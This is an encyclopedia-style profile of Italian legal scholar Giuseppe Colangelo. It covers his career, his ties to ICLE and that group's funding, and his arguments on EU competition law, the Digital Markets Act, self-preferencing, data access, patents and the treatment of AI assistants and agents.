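# Giuseppe Colangelo, scholar of competition and innovation law

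## Who is Giuseppe Colangelo, and what posts has he held?

Giuseppe Colangelo is an Italian legal scholar who teaches law and economics at the University of Basilicata. He is also now a senior scholar at the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US research centre that publishes many of his policy papers. He writes on competition law, intellectual property and the regulation of digital markets. Lately he has also written on how European Union law should treat AI assistants and agents, which is a large part of why people who follow AI markets read him. In 2026 the competition-law publisher Concurrences nominated him for two of its Antitrust Writing Awards, for work on artificial intelligence and on the Digital Markets Act, the EU's 2022 regulation of the largest platforms, according to ICLE's *Giuseppe Colangelo Nominated for Two Concurrences Awards in 2026*.

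### The law he works on

Law and economics studies legal rules by their effects on incentives, costs and welfare. A lawyer trained in it will ask which conduct a ban covers, what firms will do instead, and what harm results when an authority applies the ban to the wrong case. In *About Us*, ICLE credits the economist Ronald Coase and the lawyers Henry Manne, Richard Posner and Guido Calabresi with founding the field. Competition law is one of the areas where their approach has had the most influence.

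Competition law, which Americans call antitrust, comprises the rules against cartels, abuse of market dominance and harmful mergers. EU law does not prohibit dominance itself. To act against a dominant firm, the European Commission must define the market, establish that the firm dominates it, and show that particular conduct is capable of shutting out rivals. The firm may then offer a justification. Lawyers call this ex post enforcement, meaning that the authority acts case by case, after the conduct has occurred.

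Competition enforcement can be very slow. In November 2010 the European Commission opened proceedings against Google, in part because the company placed its own shopping-comparison results above those of competing services. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in June 2017, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision only in September 2024. Google's conduct was a case of self-preferencing, in which a platform favours its own products over those of rivals that depend on it. Another practice that often comes up in this field is tying, which means supplying one product only together with another.

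The Digital Markets Act (DMA), by contrast, is ex ante regulation. It sets duties in advance for gatekeepers, which are firms the Commission designates because businesses depend on their services to reach users. The Commission need not prove harm in each case. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it had an annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and offers the same service in at least three member states. That service must also have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the Union in each of the last three years. A company can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a firm below the thresholds after a market investigation. In September 2023 the Commission designated the first six gatekeepers: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance,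 Meta and Microsoft.

The DMA lists ten types of core platform service, including search engines, operating systems, web browsers and virtual assistants. A gatekeeper's duties apply only to the services that the Commission names in its designation decision. Google, for instance, may not rank its own services above those of rivals in its search results, regardless of the effect on competition in a given case. A new kind of product, such as an AI chatbot, therefore has to be classified before anyone can judge whether a gatekeeper's conduct breaches the rules, and Colangelo's recent writing on AI addresses this question of classification.

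Much of the disagreement among specialists is about which kind of mistake is worse. An authority that decides case by case may reach the right answer years after rivals have left the market. A duty fixed in advance takes effect sooner, but it also restricts conduct that would have been harmless or that users would have liked, and the authority never has to establish whether the conduct does harm.

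### Education and university posts

Colangelo was born in Potenza in 1975. He earned a law degree in 1998 from LUISS Guido Carli, a private university in Rome, an LL.M. (a master's degree in law) in competition law and economics in 2003 from Erasmus University Rotterdam, and a doctorate in law and economics in 2005 from LUISS. The fullest record of these years is *Prof. Giuseppe Colangelo*, a biography on the site of the Law & Economics LAB, a LUISS research group where he has been a senior research fellow since 2006. The university's own profile of him has the same dates.

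From 2006 to 2008 he was a postdoctoral researcher in comparative law at LUISS, studying how intellectual property rights and competition law interact in the US and the EU. The two can conflict because a patent entitles its owner to exclude competitors, while competition law sometimes requires a powerful firm to give them access. American and European courts have resolved this conflict differently. In 2006 the International Association for the Protection of Intellectual Property gave him its annual award for the best research on intellectual property.

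At Basilicata he teaches law and economics and antitrust law. Luiss lists his department there as Mathematics, Computer Science and Economics. He is most probably an associate professor, the lower of the two permanent professorial grades in Italy. The Law & Economics LAB, Luiss and Stanford all use that title. ICLE calls him "professor of competition law and economics" in its 2026 notice, which fits either grade. CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, uses "Professor" in the heading of its profile, *Giuseppe Colangelo*, and "Associate Professor" in the text. None of these sources mentions a promotion.

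The title that most often follows his name is Jean Monnet Professor, or holder of the Jean Monnet Chair in European Innovation Policy. A Jean Monnet chair is a teaching post in European studies that the EU funds at a university for a fixed term, normally three years. The grant supports courses and related research and does not change the holder's academic grade. The Law & Economics LAB dates his chair from 2015 to 2017, while Luiss gives 2015 to 2018, which better fits the usual term. ICLE wrote in 2026 that he "holds" the chair. He may have won a second grant, but it seems more likely that the title is still used after the funding ended, as often happens with academic titles.

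He has also taught as an adjunct professor at two other universities. At LUISS he teaches "Markets, Regulation and Law" and "Competition and Markets of Innovation", and at Bocconi University in Milan he taught "Legal Issues in Marketing" from 2017 to 2020. The records conflict here too. ICLE (2025) listed Bocconi among his current posts when it announced his appointment as senior scholar, and his Stanford biography puts the marketing course at LUISS. The Bocconi dates given here come from the Law & Economics LAB, the only one of the three sources to provide any, and its version is probably right.

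Another Giuseppe Colangelo, an economist who is also a LUISS graduate, teaches at the University of Insubria and has written on European competition policy, according to his *Curriculum Vitae of Colangelo Giuseppe* (2025). Anyone looking up the legal scholar's publications should therefore check which Colangelo wrote each one.

### Fellowships and research networks

Colangelo has been an affiliate of the Transatlantic Technology Law Forum (TTLF), run jointly by Stanford Law School and the University of Vienna, since August 2017. The role consists of research projects comparing American and European law, and Stanford Law School's page *Giuseppe Colangelo* lists three of his. One compares the treatment of big data in EU and US antitrust law, another examines data sharing and competition in financial technology, and the third evaluates the case for regulating digital platforms in Europe and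 the US.

Colangelo holds his Jean Monnet chair at the University of Basilicata and is not a Stanford professor. *Giuseppe Colangelo*, an author page at the trade publisher Competition Policy International, calls him "Jean Monnet Professor of European Innovation Policy at Stanford", but "at Stanford" appears to be an editor's mistake. The rest of the page follows Stanford's own biography of him almost word for word, and that biography doesn't include the phrase.

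He has also been a Fernand Braudel Senior Fellow, a visiting position for established academics, at the European University Institute in Florence.

In Italy, Colangelo is scientific and managing director of Deep-In, the Research Network for Digital Ecosystem, Economic Policy and Innovation. The Institute for Competitiveness (I-Com), an Italian think tank, has hosted the network since it began in early 2019. I-Com's *DEEP-IN Research Network* lists applied research, policy debates and dissemination among the network's purposes, and I-Com hopes it will become "a concrete and useful advocacy tool" for national and EU rules.

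Biographies of Colangelo differ because his position at ICLE has changed. For years he was an academic affiliate, and older pages, including ICLE's *Giuseppe Colangelo*, still describe him that way. On 5 November 2025 ICLE announced that he was joining as a senior scholar of competition policy. Under the terms that ICLE (2025) published that July, affiliates serve for three years at a time, renewable without limit. They have no formal duties, but ICLE hopes for some engagement about once a year and considers it at renewal. Affiliates may apply for research grants, which can include honoraria and salary support, and two affiliates who write together for the first time can receive up to $2,500 each.

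A senior scholar has closer ties to ICLE. Its tax filing for 2024 lists two senior scholars among its paid key employees. Colangelo took the title after the period that filing covers, so the filing doesn't show whether ICLE pays him or how much.

### ICLE's outlook and funding

ICLE describes itself as nonprofit and nonpartisan, and its stated aim is "efficient policy solutions that promote consumer welfare and global economic growth". Its staff have consistently criticized the push for tougher action against large technology firms. The legal news service Law360 called it "a right-leaning think tank" that had "railed against" US antitrust agencies' efforts to reshape enforcement. ICLE reposted that description on its site in *Geoff Manne on the Google Search Antitrust Case*.

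The scepticism extends to Europe. *The Archives*, the collected posts of ICLE's founder and president Geoffrey Manne, includes "Brussels Effect or Brussels Defect", about the countries, from Brazil to India, that have considered copying the DMA. Dirk Auer, ICLE's director of competition policy, addressed the subject in December 2025 at a congressional hearing on foreign governments' treatment of American companies (*Written Testimony of Dirk Auer*, 2025). Views vary more across ICLE's wider roster than among its staff. The roster includes the economists Steve Salop and Hal Singer, who have both argued for stronger antitrust enforcement, so being on it is weak evidence of anyone's views.

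ICLE states that it takes no government grants, does no contract research, and relies on support from "affiliated institutions, industry partners, and individuals". It does not publish a list of donors, but like other American nonprofits it must file public tax returns, which it does under its legal name, International Policy Network. According to ProPublica's *International Policy Network*, a compilation of those returns, it took in $7.37 million in 2024, 96% of it from contributions, up from $2.25 million in 2019.

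A few of ICLE's donors disclosed their contributions in their own filings. InfluenceWatch, the conservative Capital Research Center's database of advocacy groups, found that the Charles Koch Institute gave $592,000 in 2021, which would be about 12% of ICLE's revenue that year. It also found that in 2022 the Sarah Scaife Foundation gave $125,000 and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade body whose members include Google and other large platforms, gave $100,000.

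Google also gives directly. The name International Policy Network appears in Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* (2025), a list of the groups that receive the most substantial contributions from the company's US policy team. The list doesn't give amounts. It is long and politically mixed, and includes both the libertarian Cato Institute and the left-leaning Center for American Progress. Google says in *Transparency* that such groups set their own agendas and that its support does not mean it endorses their views.

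The main published criticism is *Google Academics Inc*, a 2017 report by the Google Transparency Project. It identified 329 papers on policy matters of interest to Google, published between 2005 and 2017, that the company had in some way funded, and found that in 66% of cases the authors had not disclosed the funding. Its complaint about ICLE is that only four of ten papers Manne published between 2010 and 2016 on questions that mattered to Google acknowledged the company's support. This complaint does not involve Colangelo's work.

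The headline total of 329 papers is a looser measure. Nearly half were counted only because the author worked for, or was affiliated with, a group that Google funded. By that standard, anything an ICLE scholar writes on platform regulation would qualify, whether or not the author received any of the money.

The critics also had undisclosed donors. The project belonged to the Campaign for Accountability, and Fortune (2016) reported that Oracle, then in a bitter lawsuit with Google, was paying for it. The group's deputy director declined to name the other funders. Google responded to the 2017 report in *Responding to the “Campaign for Accountability” report on academic research*, saying that it requires grantees to disclose its funding and that many of the academics in the report had heavily criticised the company. In its standing account of its independence, ICLE does not address the point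 about Manne's papers, but says that resident scholars and affiliates work on the issues they consider most pressing.

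## What has he argued about platforms, data and patents, and with whom?

By 2020 the European Commission and authorities in Britain, Germany and the United States were considering new rules for the largest online platforms. In his research from those years, Colangelo examined why so many officials no longer thought competition law was enough, and whether they were right.

### Regulation in place of antitrust

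He examined the question with Marco Cappai, a legal scholar at Roma Tre University in Rome, in the working paper *Navigating the Platform Age* (2020) and the journal article *Taming digital gatekeepers* (2021). Lawmakers have traditionally kept economic regulation for markets where competition cannot work. Nobody gains from a second set of water pipes, for example, so a regulator sets the terms on which companies may use the first. Competition law covers most of the rest of the economy. The proposals for platforms fitted neither pattern. Their drafters proposed standing bans, for the largest firms, on practices that authorities were already pursuing in antitrust cases. Cappai and Colangelo call this a "more regulatory approach" to antitrust law.

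They consider two explanations for it. The first is that digital markets really are different. A platform costs less per user as it grows, attracts more sellers because it has more buyers, and can use data from one service to improve another, so a single firm may come to dominate the market and stay dominant. The second is that the new rules are an "enforcement short-cut", which lets authorities act against practices they suspect without meeting the usual burden of proof.

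The remedy depends on the answer. A market that cannot correct itself may need permanent rules. If authorities are merely too slow, lawmakers could give them more staff or make it easier for them to suspend conduct during an investigation. The firm could then still try to show that its conduct does no harm. In his papers with Cappai, Colangelo poses this as an open question. He answers it in a chapter he wrote alone, *Evaluating the Case for Regulation of Digital Platforms*, where he concludes that the revival of regulation is probably due more to an alleged failure of enforcement than to "an authentic market failure".

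The Commission's account of the DMA partly supports his argument. In a 2024 speech quoted in *The metrics of the DMA's success*, it described the thinking behind the law as "very much influenced by our antitrust enforcement experience", and listed its cases against Google, Apple and Amazon. The Commission sees this as a strength of the law because it had seen the same kinds of conduct repeatedly. That defence would be stronger if the courts had tested the cases first, but no EU court had ruled on the Google Shopping or Android decisions when the Commission proposed the DMA in December 2020.

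In *Regulating digital platforms*, an October 2020 blog post, Colangelo argued that a large platform's advantage depends heavily on whether its customers also use rival services. He therefore wanted authorities to make switching easier and encourage interoperability, meaning that one firm's products work with another's. He called for "regulatory humility" and would limit regulation to structural problems in particular markets. The EU chose the Digital Markets Act (DMA) instead, and by April 2026 the Commission had added Booking to the six original gatekeepers, according to the Istituto Affari Internazionali (IAI), an Italian think tank.

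### Google Shopping and self-preferencing

The DMA's ban on self-preferencing applies alongside ordinary competition law, which both the Commission and national authorities enforce. In *Antitrust Unchained*, Colangelo (2023) argues that self-preferencing should not also be an offence in itself under competition law. University repositories list eight Scopus citations for this article and 14 for the one with Cappai, which are modest figures for a crowded field.

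Google Shopping is his main example. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024), in 13 European countries Google showed its own results in boxes with pictures, while competing services appeared only as plain blue links, which Google's algorithms could push further down.

Lawyers had to decide what kind of abuse this was, because each kind has its own test. Under the Bronner judgment of 1998, a dominant firm that refuses a rival access to its property breaks the law only if, among other things, the rival cannot realistically do business without it. For tying, an authority must show that customers cannot get one product without the other. For discrimination, it must show that unequal terms put a trading partner at a real competitive disadvantage. The Commission classified the conduct as "leveraging", the use of power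 in one market to gain an advantage in another. It called this a well-established form of abuse and saw no need for a new test.

In ICLE's *Antitrust Unchained*, the 2022 version of the article, Colangelo objects that leveraging covers several different abuses. Tying and loyalty rebates can both be leveraging, and the courts require different proof for each. An authority that can simply accuse a firm of self-preferencing no longer has to meet any of these tests. He calls the label "a convenient shortcut" in Truth on the Market's *The Case Against Self-Preferencing as a New Antitrust Offense* (2022), his summary of the argument. He also thinks the practice is often harmless. Any company that makes both a phone and its camera app will favour itself in some way, and customers may well like the result.

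An English court reached a different result on similar facts. Streetmap, an online map company, sued Google for placing a clickable Google Maps image near the top of its search results and showing Streetmap only as a blue link lower down. In 2016 the High Court ruled for Google. The judge found that the image improved the search page, that users could still click through to other maps, and that the image had not steered an appreciable number of customers away from Streetmap. The judge also held that the improvement would have justified Google's conduct even if the image had done so.

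Google's demotion of its rivals in the shopping case may explain much of this, because Streetmap had complained mainly about how prominently Google displayed its own results. In 2021, on Google's first appeal in the shopping case, the EU's General Court held that a platform's prominent display of its own results is not necessarily abusive, but it treated the demotion as a "constituent element" of the abuse.

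The General Court gave four reasons for finding against Google. A search engine's purpose is to be open to all content, Google was "superdominant" in search, and new competitors faced very high barriers. The court also found Google's conduct abnormal for a search engine, particularly because Google had treated all shopping services alike until its own, Froogle, failed. Colangelo describes these criteria as "both Google-specific and search engine-specific", and doubts that anyone could build a general offence on them. Deutscher (2021) also found the judgment incomplete, arguing in *Google Shopping and the Quest for a Legal Test for Self-preferencing* that it left open how far competition law may interfere with a dominant firm's product design.

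Within weeks the Italian competition authority went further, fining Amazon more than €1.1 billion for reserving benefits, including the Prime label, for sellers who used Amazon's own warehouses and delivery. The authority called this a form of tying. Colangelo replies that sellers could hire another delivery firm and stay on the marketplace, so nobody had forced them to buy anything. That is formally right, but the choice was expensive. Sellers without Prime missed events such as Black Friday and were less likely to win the Buy Box, the prominent slot that generates the vast majority of sales.

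The Court of Justice's 2024 judgment dismissing Google's final appeal matched about half of what Colangelo had argued for. The court held that there is no general rule that a dominant firm departs from fair competition whenever it favours its own products, so self-preferencing is not automatically an offence. An authority must show, with specific evidence, that the conduct is at least capable of excluding rivals.

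In 2022 Colangelo argued that the General Court had in effect described Google's results page as an essential facility, meaning something that rivals cannot do without, and should therefore have applied the strict Bronner test. The Court of Justice disagreed, because Bronner concerns a firm that keeps its property to itself, and Google had already let its rivals onto the page. An order to treat rivals fairly also restricts Google's freedom much less than an order to let them in. An authority that challenges unfair terms of access therefore does not have to prove that the access is indispensable.

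The Court's reasoning may also apply more widely than the four criteria that Colangelo thought so narrow. The Court gave weight to three circumstances: rival shopping services depended heavily on traffic from Google, they could not effectively replace it, and users rarely looked beyond the first few results. A marketplace or an app store might meet all three. Authorities therefore probably have more room to act than he thought in 2022, though they have to make the case each time. MLex's *EU's Google victory emboldens enforcers in pursuit of Big Tech* asked which circumstances would count in the next case, and noted that the DMA's ban might make the question academic for now.

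### Access to data and app stores

Some authorities have stretched self-preferencing to cover the use of data. In November 2020 the Commission accused Amazon of using independent sellers' confidential sales figures to guide its own retail business. Colangelo answered that Amazon's product reviews are public, that any competitor can buy a product and take it apart, and that shoppers gain when Amazon sells a cheaper version. No court ruled on the dispute, because Amazon promised to stop using the data and the Commission closed the case in December 2022.

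He and Oscar Borgogno, an Italian legal scholar, have studied laws that require a firm to share data with its rivals. The main example is open banking. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a customer can authorise another company to read their account data or start payments from the account. The bank must give that company secure access and may not demand a contract first. In an ordinary antitrust case, the newcomer would probably have to show, under the Bronner ruling, that it could not do business without the data. The directive removes the need for that proof by setting the duty in advance for every bank. Britain and Australia have similar schemes, and Colangelo and Pankhudi Khandelwal have compared the different models in the TTLF working paper series.

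Colangelo points out that, under the 2021 Slovak Telekom judgment, a competition authority does not have to prove that access is indispensable if regulation already requires the firm to grant it. The DMA's access duties may therefore make antitrust cases against gatekeepers easier to win.

Colangelo accepts regulation in banking because he considers data "a real bottleneck" there, and because customers rarely change banks. But a large technology company can obtain account data with the customer's consent, combine it with data it already holds, and take over the bank's relationship with that customer. Banks get no matching right to the technology company's data. Some policymakers have therefore proposed keeping these companies out of finance. Colangelo acknowledges the danger but thinks a ban would be worse, because he argues that the banks are the gatekeepers in banking and a ban would shield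 them from their strongest challengers. EU lawmakers have since taken the opposite view in a related field. The Data Act of 2023 lets users of connected devices pass their data to other companies, but not to DMA gatekeepers.

Borgogno and Colangelo then turned to app stores in a working paper called "Platform and Device Neutrality Regime". A neutral store would treat its owner's apps and rival apps alike, and a neutral phone would let its user install other stores and delete the apps that came with it. A companion article in ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, is about whether antitrust or regulation is the better way to deal with Apple and Google, after investigations and private lawsuits over their app stores.

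Two later cases against Apple illustrate the comparison. Apple had barred app developers from telling users about cheaper ways to pay outside its store. Spotify complained to the Commission in March 2019, and the Commission fined Apple €1.8 billion under competition law in March 2024. Apple had to comply with the DMA from that same month, and by April 2025 the Commission had fined it €500 million for similar restrictions. Regulation was much faster, though the officials who applied the DMA could build on five years of earlier work. The DMA did not require a finding of harm, but in the competition case the Commission found that many users may have paid more for music subscriptions because of Apple's rule.

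### Whether a privacy breach can be an abuse

Colangelo wrote about Germany's Facebook case with Mariateresa Maggiolino, a law professor at Bocconi. In February 2019 the German competition authority ordered Facebook to stop combining users' Facebook data with data from Instagram, WhatsApp and outside websites unless the users freely agreed. It found that Facebook's terms broke the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and that this breach was also an abuse of Facebook's dominant position.

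The two authors were sceptical. A small company can break privacy law as easily as a large one, so the breach alone does not show that competition has suffered. A court in Düsseldorf reasoned similarly when it suspended the order in August 2019, saying that people who give data to Facebook remain free to give the same data to a competitor. Germany's Federal Court of Justice reversed the suspension in June 2020, finding that many users could not realistically do without Facebook and had no option to use it with less data collection. That argument is more convincing than the authority's original one because it identifies what users lost through the lack of competition.

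The Düsseldorf court then referred the dispute to the EU Court of Justice, which ruled on 4 July 2023 that a competition authority may examine whether a dominant firm has complied with the GDPR. The authority must cooperate with the privacy regulators, however, and may not depart from a decision they have already made about the same conduct. A breach can be an important clue that the firm is not competing fairly, but, like self-preferencing, it is not automatically an abuse. Meta, Facebook's parent company, later withdrew its appeal, and the German authority closed the case in October 2024.

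By then the DMA had made much of the dispute unnecessary, because it forbids gatekeepers to combine personal data across their services without consent, regardless of the effect on competition. Lawmakers had again taken a prohibition from an antitrust case before the courts had finally decided it, a pattern Cappai and Colangelo had described.

### Patents

In his work on standard-essential patents, Colangelo returns to his postdoctoral subject, the conflict between intellectual property and competition law. A 5G phone has to follow the 5G standard, which incorporates thousands of patented inventions that a manufacturer cannot design around. The owners generally promise to license these patents on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, but nobody has defined a fair price. An owner can threaten to have the phone taken off the market, while a manufacturer can use the technology and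 put off paying for years.

Courts in different countries compete to settle these disputes, sometimes with worldwide effect. Colangelo and Valerio Torti have compared how the EU, the United States and China use anti-suit injunctions, orders that forbid a company to pursue the same dispute in a foreign court.

In 2023 the Commission proposed a public register of standard-essential patents, checks on whether they were really essential, and an attempt to settle the royalty out of court before most lawsuits could go ahead. Colangelo co-wrote a post on Truth on the Market that criticised a leaked draft and called the new rules "decidedly unnecessary" in its title. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of lawmakers agreeing.

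His 2026 criticism concerns licensing negotiation groups, in which several companies that need the same patents bargain jointly with the owner. The Commission deals with these groups in its 2026 rules and guidelines on technology licensing. Joint talks save time and can help small firms that have no patent lawyers. But they also let buyers agree among themselves on what to pay, which can amount to a cartel. A patent owner also suffers more when a whole industry delays than when one company does.

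Supporters call negotiation groups "reverse patent pools", after pools in which several owners license their patents as one package. Colangelo counts that description among the "tall tales" in his title, and treats each procedural change in this field as "a skirmish over bargaining power". The comparison with pools is indeed loose. Patents in a well-designed pool complement one another, so a single package can cost less than separate licences, whereas the members of a negotiation group are often competitors who would otherwise have bargained alone.

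### How well the arguments fit together

In most of this work, Colangelo wants proof that a firm's conduct harms competition, not merely a competitor, before the law forbids it. He makes an exception for open banking, where he accepts a duty imposed on all banks in advance, without proof that any of them has harmed competition, because customers seldom switch banks and the banks hold the data that newcomers need. Supporters of the DMA say much the same about phones and search engines. He therefore disagrees with them less about whether such duties can ever be justified than about how easily people can leave a large platform and how soon a new rival could displace it.

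## What does he think EU law should do about AI services?

Colangelo doubts that the Digital Markets Act (DMA) suits AI. Lawmakers wrote it for large platforms such as search engines and app stores, but AI assistants may soon change how people search, browse and shop. He made this case in *The DMA's AI Dilemma*, published by Truth on the Market in April 2026, just after the European Commission first reviewed the law.

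ICLE develops the argument in two longer white papers from 2026, *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents* and *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*. Both cite Colangelo's earlier work, and the second shares much of his article's wording, so he probably wrote or helped write both. ICLE also filed nearly the same text as the first paper with the French competition authority in its own name, so the views in that paper are at least ICLE's.

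### The gap in the DMA

AI can come under the DMA in two ways. A gatekeeper may build it into a service that the Commission has already designated, as Google did when it added AI Overviews, its machine-written summaries, to its search results. The duties attached to Google Search then apply to the summaries too, and the Commission is monitoring whether they comply with the ban on self-preferencing. An AI company may also become a gatekeeper itself, but only if its product fits one of the types of core platform service the DMA lists. A chatbot that a newcomer offers on its own website doesn't clearly fit any of them, so OpenAI could have hundreds of millions of users without having any of a gatekeeper's duties.

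This matters more because ChatGPT's users can already look for hotels through Booking.com or Expedia and buy goods from Etsy or Walmart without leaving the conversation. ICLE distinguishes such assistants, which respond to a user's prompts, from agents, which carry out tasks across other software with some autonomy. If agents come to do much of people's shopping, hotels may depend on OpenAI for guests as they now depend on Google.

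In its review, the Commission concluded that the DMA was fit for purpose and could keep pace with AI. Colangelo calls this "both right and wrong". The law covers AI inside gatekeepers' services, but the Commission looked mainly at those firms and much less at the newcomers that might displace them.

### Whether AI markets resemble platform markets

The DMA is based on the assumption that platforms become entrenched partly because their users attract one another. ICLE argues that this effect is much weaker for AI models, because someone who asks a chatbot to edit a letter gains little from other people using it. Data still helps, but developers increasingly manage with smaller datasets or synthetic (computer-generated) data. Investors have also funded new entrants, including OpenAI, which announced in March 2026 that it had raised $122 billion. ICLE reasons that OpenAI and Anthropic would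 hardly have risen as they did if Google and Meta could simply extend their dominance to AI.

That is good evidence that a newcomer can beat the incumbents, but weaker evidence that the market will stay open once a newcomer has won. By ICLE's own figures, ChatGPT had about 86% of global chatbot traffic between April 2024 and March 2025, and still about 65% in January 2026. EU courts normally treat a lasting share above 50% as evidence of dominance. As ICLE says, the fall shows that a lead can shrink quickly. But ICLE links the fall to competition from Google's Gemini, so some of the lost traffic probably went to an existing gatekeeper.

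The economists ICLE cites are also less reassuring than its summary of them. ICLE relies partly on Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright for the view that AI differs from earlier platforms, but acknowledges in a footnote their warning that AI agents may replace one kind of gatekeeper with another. An agent with more customers could learn to make better recommendations, attract still more customers, and then charge suppliers heavily for access. Customers' data would improve the agent even if customers gained nothing directly from one another's presence.

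### When to act

ICLE worries mainly about timing. Nobody yet knows which AI products will last or how their makers will earn money, and a duty imposed now might stop developers from trying designs that users would have liked. Regulators might also mistake a temporary lead for lasting power. But ICLE accepts that "waiting too long may allow new gatekeeping positions to harden".

ICLE grants that the EU's reason for adopting the DMA, the slowness of competition law, also supports extending the DMA to AI companies. It writes that European policymakers must consider doing so unless they are willing to abandon that approach. ICLE then asks for a "distinct competition-policy framework" instead, but never sets out what it would contain, including any duties, thresholds or evidence that should prompt the EU to act. For now, its advice amounts to relying on competition law and the duties that gatekeepers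 already have.

ICLE wants something new because many DMA duties target companies with two roles, such as a marketplace owner that also sells on its own marketplace. An AI company might control access to customers without competing with the businesses it recommends. In that case, adding "AI assistants" to the list would impose some duties that make little sense. But other duties don't depend on a double role. For example, gatekeepers must let users take their data to another service, which could matter a great deal to someone whose assistant has stored years of conversations.

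Goehsl (2026), in *Future proofing the DMA for Agentic AI*, also doubts whether the DMA covers AI agents but draws the opposite conclusion. According to ICLE, Goehsl wants the Commission to start a market investigation soon into adding AI services to the list. One possible reason not to wait is the history of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems. The Commission's 2021 draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers wrote most of those rules after ChatGPT appeared. An investigation also wouldn't bind anyone, since the Commission has 18 months to report its findings, and Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on any new category. Much of ICLE's case against acting too early therefore applies to imposing duties, and hardly at all to starting an investigation.

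In *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?*, Bostoen and Krämer (2025) see a smaller gap in the DMA. They consider the risk that gatekeepers will shut out independent agents and that powerful agents will shut out other businesses. They find no significant hole in the DMA's coverage of existing gatekeepers' conduct. They think the Commission could soon designate some agents as virtual assistants, a category the DMA already lists, although new legislation would be legally safer in the longer term. CERRE published the report with support or input from Meta, Qualcomm, and telecoms regulators in France, Greece and Britain.

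The wording of the DMA supports them. It defines a virtual assistant as software that processes a user's requests and, based on them, provides access to other services or controls connected devices. A chatbot that only drafts text would probably fall outside this definition, but ChatGPT with Booking.com, Spotify and a checkout built in seems much closer to meeting it. ICLE itself describes those features in detail.

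The Commission has left the DMA unchanged because its review found it "too early for legislative changes", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, and officials will concentrate on enforcing the existing rules. The Commission also admitted that the DMA "will not be able to tackle every competition issue" in AI, and that competition law must deal with new kinds of conduct. Critics who share none of ICLE's worries about AI question the Commission's confidence in the law. Wolters Kluwer's *All that Glitters is not a DMA Review* includes the objection that a few good results, such as 45% of users refusing to let gatekeepers combine their personal data, don't prove the law effective.

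Even without an amendment to the DMA, the Commission could still designate an AI company as a gatekeeper under it. In June 2026, large technology companies were giving the Commission figures on how many people used their assistants, as Crofts (2026) reported in *AI assistants face EU review for possible 'gatekeeper' designation*. These assistants include those of OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which is a gatekeeper.

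France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, came fairly close to ICLE's view on timing. In its July 2026 opinion, *AI agents*, the authority found that it was too early to predict how the sector would develop. It recommended close monitoring and full use of the existing rules, and encouraged companies to adopt open standards and make their products work together.

### Meta AI inside WhatsApp

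ICLE tests its argument on an ordinary competition case, the investigation that the Italian competition authority opened in July 2025 into Meta for building its assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp. Meta had put the assistant in the app's search bar, and users could not remove it. The authority suspects that Meta is using its power in messaging to win customers for its AI. If Meta also trains the assistant on those customers' conversations, its advantage could grow.

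This is a tying case, so the authority must prove that WhatsApp and Meta AI are separate products, that Meta is dominant in messaging, that users have no real way to get WhatsApp without Meta AI, and that the arrangement is capable of shutting out rival assistants.

ICLE accepts that the authority has plenty of precedent. In 2007 the EU's General Court upheld the case against Microsoft for bundling a media player with Windows, because bundling put the player on nearly every personal computer and rivals had no comparable way to reach users. In 2024 the Commission found that Meta had abused its dominance by tying its classified ads service, Marketplace, to Facebook.

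ICLE doubts the last of the four elements. It thinks exclusion "cannot be presumed" in such an unsettled market, because rivals may offset Meta's advantage with a better product or by reaching people in other ways. ChatGPT became the most popular chatbot even though OpenAI didn't own a messaging app, while Meta AI had about 0.2% of the market in the year to March 2025 and less than 1% in January 2026.

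Those last figures are probably much weaker evidence than ICLE suggests. The 0.2% covers the same period as ICLE's figure for ChatGPT's share of chatbot traffic and seems to come from the same count. A count of visits to chatbot websites would miss people who use Meta AI inside WhatsApp, who are the people the case is about. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in May 2025 that Meta AI had a billion monthly users across the company's apps.

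ICLE also shifts to a stricter legal test. It first asks, correctly, whether the conduct is capable of excluding rivals, but in its conclusion it asks whether integration "actually forecloses" them. In its Google Shopping judgment, the Court of Justice required only that conduct be capable of exclusion. An authority that had to wait for actual exclusion would often act too late to restore competition.

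ICLE's best support comes from an American court. Judge Amit Mehta, who had found that Google illegally maintained its search monopoly, refused to bar the company from favouring its Gemini assistant in its Chrome browser. He wrote that such favouring is "precisely how the emerging—and highly competitive—GenAI marketplace operates". ICLE, which receives money from Google, infers that a ban on integration could protect ChatGPT from its strongest challengers. That risk is real, but Mehta was choosing a remedy for Google's conduct in search, and a court assessing Meta's position in messaging might weigh the facts differently.

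The investigation has since grown. In October 2025 Meta changed its terms for businesses on WhatsApp to exclude companies whose main product there is an AI assistant, though a shop may still use AI to answer its customers. Meta says WhatsApp's business service exists to connect companies with customers, and that supporting general chatbots would take substantial resources. In December 2025 the Italian authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms while it investigated, and Brazil's authority also acted against them. In February 2026 the Commission told Meta it might impose interim measures of its own.

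These terms are harder to defend by ICLE's own reasoning, which depends on rivals having other ways to reach people. ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity do, but smaller assistants such as Luzia and Zapia have no distribution channels of their own, so losing WhatsApp could hurt them far more. ICLE notes this difference but concentrates on how Meta places its own assistant and doesn't explore what the difference implies.

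### Google's phones and search data

In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings under the DMA to specify what Google must share with its AI rivals. One part concerns Android. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, supports the draft measures the Commission issued in April. Google's Gemini can respond to a gesture, read what is on the screen, act inside other apps and run models on the phone itself. The draft would require Google to give qualifying rivals equivalent access to such features. Bruegel expected a final decision in July 2026, and argues against delay because AI services improve with use, so an early lead for Google could be hard to reverse.

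ICLE cites these proceedings as proof that the existing DMA can handle gatekeepers' AI. They support that claim, but they are hard to reconcile with ICLE's other claim, that large platforms have no decisive advantage in AI. The Commission is acting because it believes other assistants need access to Android to compete effectively with Gemini.

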